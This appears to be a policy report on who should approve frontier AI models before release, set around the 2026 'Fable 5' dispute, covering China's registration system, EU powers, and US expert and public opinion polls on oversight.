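Government and private testers spent weeks on Fable 5's safeguards and considered them strong, but within three days of the launch Amazon's researchers had found a technique that alarmed the Treasury Secretary. The testers had either missed it or seen similar techniques and thought them harmless. In both cases, the review before release didn't settle whether the model could stay on the market, so a regulator would need a way to revisit its decision without starting over.

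### Registration in China

China has required permission for longer than any other country. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The company tests its own service and applies to the provincial office, which passes the application to the national office. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and requires at least 90% of the sampled answers to be acceptable.

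By the agency's count, it had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, or about 20 a month. Baidu had shown its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 and opened it to the public on August 31, about two weeks after the rules took effect. A government office can thus handle many applications when it has a written test and the companies do most of the work themselves.

But the Chinese system mostly checks what a model says, including whether its answers are politically acceptable. Checking a sample of answers is much easier than estimating the chance that a model will help someone cause a catastrophe. Political influence is part of the test's purpose, and the agency publishes which services it has registered but not why it refused others. The system's speed therefore suggests that review can be fast when officials know exactly what they are looking for, but the American officials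 reviewing Fable 5 did not know that.

### Four months of European powers

A developer has more formal protection in the European Union than under either American restriction, because a court can review the European Commission's decisions on general-purpose models. By December, the Commission had apparently not ordered any frontier model off the market. It had been able to impose fines for only four months, which is too short to tell whether it was being careful, had found nothing serious or lacked the staff to act.

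European customers lost access to a frontier model in 2026 because of an order from the US government. Anthropic's shutdown on June 12 applied worldwide, and in early July it was still uncertain when companies in allied countries would regain access to its most capable models. A European regulator can forbid a release in Europe, but it cannot make an American company offer a model that the US government wants to withhold.

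## What experts and the public say they want

While officials and developers negotiated in private over Fable 5, pollsters asked Americans who should decide whether a model is safe. Most respondents wanted somebody outside the company to check a model before release, and more would leave the final decision to the government than to developers. The pollsters did not offer an independent committee inside the company as a choice. An older survey of experts included a board committee but not government approval.

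### What AI experts supported in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports a survey of how far specialists agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. Of the 92 people invited, 51 answered in April and May 2023. Twenty-five of them worked at AI developers, and most of the others worked at universities, think tanks and nonprofits.

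| Practice | Agreed | Strongly agreed | Number asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of models | 98% | 84% | 51 |
| Outside audits of governance | 86% | 46% | 37 |
| Internal audit team | 86% | 51% | 51 |
| Board risk committee | 81% | 54% | 37 |
| Registering large training runs with a government | 78% | 37% | 51 |
| Notifying a government before deployment | 73% | 25% | 51 |

More experts supported a board committee than notifying a government. Excluding those who answered "I don't know" widens the gap, with 91% agreeing with the committee and 77% with notification. But none of the 50 statements proposed a licence or government approval, and the statement about the committee did not give it power to stop a release, so the experts did not choose between mandated safety committees and government approval.

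The developers' staff preferred the committee to notification. On a scale from −2 to 2, they gave the committee an average of 1.61 and notification 0.55, while everyone else gave them 1.08 and 1.23. Staff may have known how little officials understood, or they may have disliked outsiders interfering. The difference could also be chance, since some of these averages came from as few as 12 people, and Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any single statement.

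The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses in the survey. They chose whom to invite and probably favoured people they knew. They also suspect that abstract wording made it easy to agree, because a respondent could support "a board risk committee" without deciding who would appoint it. As far as they could tell, no developer had such a committee yet. Respondents had not seen OpenAI's committee keep its proceedings secret or the Commerce Department take a model offline, either of which might have changed their answers.

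### The company or the government?

The AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, 2026, just before the order against Anthropic. In the survey, 65% said government review before release should be required, and 22% said it should be voluntary. When asked about safety standards, 62% wanted the government to set them and check compliance, while 24% preferred to leave both to the companies. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact questions.

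Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 adults a week later, when Fable 5 was already offline. In the survey, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies, 15% thought the companies should, and 35% were unsure. When asked about Anthropic's model, 30% trusted the government more to determine whether it was safe and 14% trusted Anthropic more, but 56% did not know enough about the dispute to have an opinion.

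The question about who should have the final say included an argument for the companies, that "they understand the technology better than regulators", but none for the government. Respondents still chose the government by more than three to one, so the argument seems to persuade few people that companies should have the final say.

According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans would give the government the final say. Support for required review over voluntary review varied more by age. It was 50% among voters under 35 and 65% among all voters, according to the poll reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

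### How the wording changes the answer

Testing, review and veto are very different government powers, but headlines often report support for any of them as support for "oversight". The table starts with proposals for testing and review and ends with powers to overrule a company.

| Proposal | For | Against, or for the alternative | Unsure | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% | AI Policy Institute |
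| Government experts test models, in cooperation with companies | 59% | 23% | 18% | AI Policy Institute |
| Companies must submit models for government review | 65% | 22% | 14% | AI Policy Institute |
| Formal government review, instead of relying mostly on companies' tests | 68% | 20% | 12% | AI Policy Institute |
| Independent evaluators must review models before deployment | 89% | 12% | Not offered | Verasight |
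| Government can block a model "found to pose a risk" | 81% | 19% | Not offered | Verasight |
| Government has the final say in a dispute | 49% | 15% | 35% | Verasight |

A developer could obey the first rule by testing its own model and keeping the results private. The third rule would require it to submit the model to the government, but the question did not specify whether officials could refuse permission. The 65% who supported required review may therefore include people who would oppose requiring government approval before deployment.

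The fourth proposal is closest to government approval, because the AI Policy Institute compared it to the review of new drugs and described a process that models must go through "before they can be widely released". But the alternative combined company testing with a government that steps in mainly after something goes wrong, so someone who wanted companies to do the testing and the government to act early had no suitable answer.

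Only the question about blocking clearly describes a power to stop a model, and it leaves out who would identify the risk and how large it must be. Every frontier model poses some risk, so supporters presumably imagined a serious one. The result is good evidence of support for an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, but weaker evidence of support for the MONITOR Act, which would require permission for every covered model.

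Support for the government also falls from 81% to 49% between the last two rows, but most of that drop may come from the "unsure" option, which Verasight offered only for the second question. Among people who picked a side on that question, 77% chose the government. Those who were unsure might divide differently if they had to choose, so the true level of support for a government veto is uncertain, but it is clearly higher than support for leaving the decision to companies.

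The alternative offered in a poll can affect answers even more. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, 63% chose the ban. Only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. Many of the 63% had evidently chosen the ban because they disliked the idea of no regulation.

The same could be true of government-led standards. Respondents preferred them by 62% to 24% over an arrangement with "the companies themselves evaluating whether they are meeting those standards". An independent committee with a veto might do considerably better than self-evaluation did. A fair poll would offer respondents the committee, the regulator, both or neither, and would tell a random half that the company chooses the committee's members. It could then measure how much of the public's objection is to private decisions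 and how much is to companies judging themselves.

Gallup came closer to testing whether people want both. In its survey, 54% said the government should make the rules for AI safety, 53% said companies should agree on shared rules, and 16% said each company should make its own. The first two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least some people wanted both government and company rules. Gallup also found that 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests. But the questions about rules did not cover government approval of individual models or safety committees inside each company.

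Naming a politician can change poll results too. Verasight asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, and told a random half of respondents that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it, and among Republicans it fell from 59% to 48%. Naming Senator Schiff in a poll on the MONITOR Act might have a similar effect, although the Sanders proposal has nothing to do with approving models.

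### Little trust in either

Few Americans trust either AI companies or the federal government to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. In a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, conducted in November and December 2025 and published by Anthropic (2026), 15% trusted the companies, 20% trusted the government and 43% trusted independent experts. Anthropic paid for a survey that reflects badly on its own industry, which makes the result more believable. But the company also campaigns for independent testing and for giving the government power to block models, so the findings suit its policy position.

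In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, a researcher at the think tank RAND, and his co-authors, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, report on a survey of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. Of those surveyed, 78% rated monitoring and oversight of the most capable AI systems at least six out of ten for importance. But when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above".

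Sargent and colleagues interpret not choosing any of the listed arrangements as having no opinion, though some respondents may have distrusted every body on the list. Among people who chose one, partnerships between countries or between government and business were more popular than either private firms or the US government alone. This fits the idea that two bodies can complement each other. However, the question was about who should run advanced AI, and a person might want one organisation to run a model and another to check it.

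Partisanship also affects trust in the regulator. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively, a reversal of the earlier pattern. A likely reason is that a Republican was president. In a CBS News poll, most Americans doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. Trust in a regulator may therefore change after an election, even if the law and the staff stay the same.

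People can want more regulation while doubting that it will be good. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters in a Fox News poll that May called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address the issue. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in August, 59% of Americans favoured strict regulation and 25% favoured minimal regulation. Either a law requiring strong internal committees or government approval could satisfy many of these people.

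Many people would be suspicious of a committee designed by the industry. In Verasight's survey, 43% of respondents thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% thought they did so mainly to protect the public. People might react the same way to the White House Accord, which six companies signed three months after the survey.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, found that Americans who scored high on AI knowledge wanted stricter regulation, while those who scored low were more willing to rely on AI companies for guidance. But people who described themselves as experts, used AI often or worked in the technology industry were also more open to the companies' involvement. Confidence in one's own expertise and familiarity with AI may therefore affect opinion differently from knowledge.

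### How much the issue weighed in November 2026

Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in an NBC News exit poll on the midterm elections, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) gives the combined figure of 56% but describes it as covering "AI and data centers". The difference matters because many voters object to data centres for reasons, such as electricity prices, that have little to do with whether a model is safe.

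CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that over half of voters considered AI data centres a major factor, though not the most important one. People who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby. Lau and colleagues see the elections as a mandate to address AI policy but think the form of the response is unclear. The exit polls show that members of Congress have a political reason to act, but they contain no evidence that voters prefer a regulator to a committee.

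### Acceptance is not the same as effectiveness

Public opinion affects an oversight body's *legitimacy*, meaning whether people accept its right to decide. Sargent and colleagues argue that people may resist even a technically sound oversight system if they distrust the institutions running it. In the United States, a law that made each company's committee the final judge would therefore start at a disadvantage. Appointing independent experts not chosen by the company would probably help, as would a public body that could overrule the committee. These surveys covered only Americans, so they are weak evidence of what people in Britain or the EU would accept.

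Surveys could also help safety committees and regulators decide how much danger is acceptable. A pollster could ask, for example, whether people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of a deadly epidemic in return for faster medical research. The answers would not be binding, but they would be better than guessing what risks the public will accept.

The polls cannot establish which body would catch more of the dangerous models. Most of Verasight's respondents did not know enough about the Fable dispute to take a side, and even those who followed it closely could not see the government's test results. People who want the government to have the final say may believe it has the right to decide, without expecting officials to find more faults. Experts' opinions could be more useful, but Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons. It would be more informative to ask people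 who have tested models for both a developer and a government what each institution missed.
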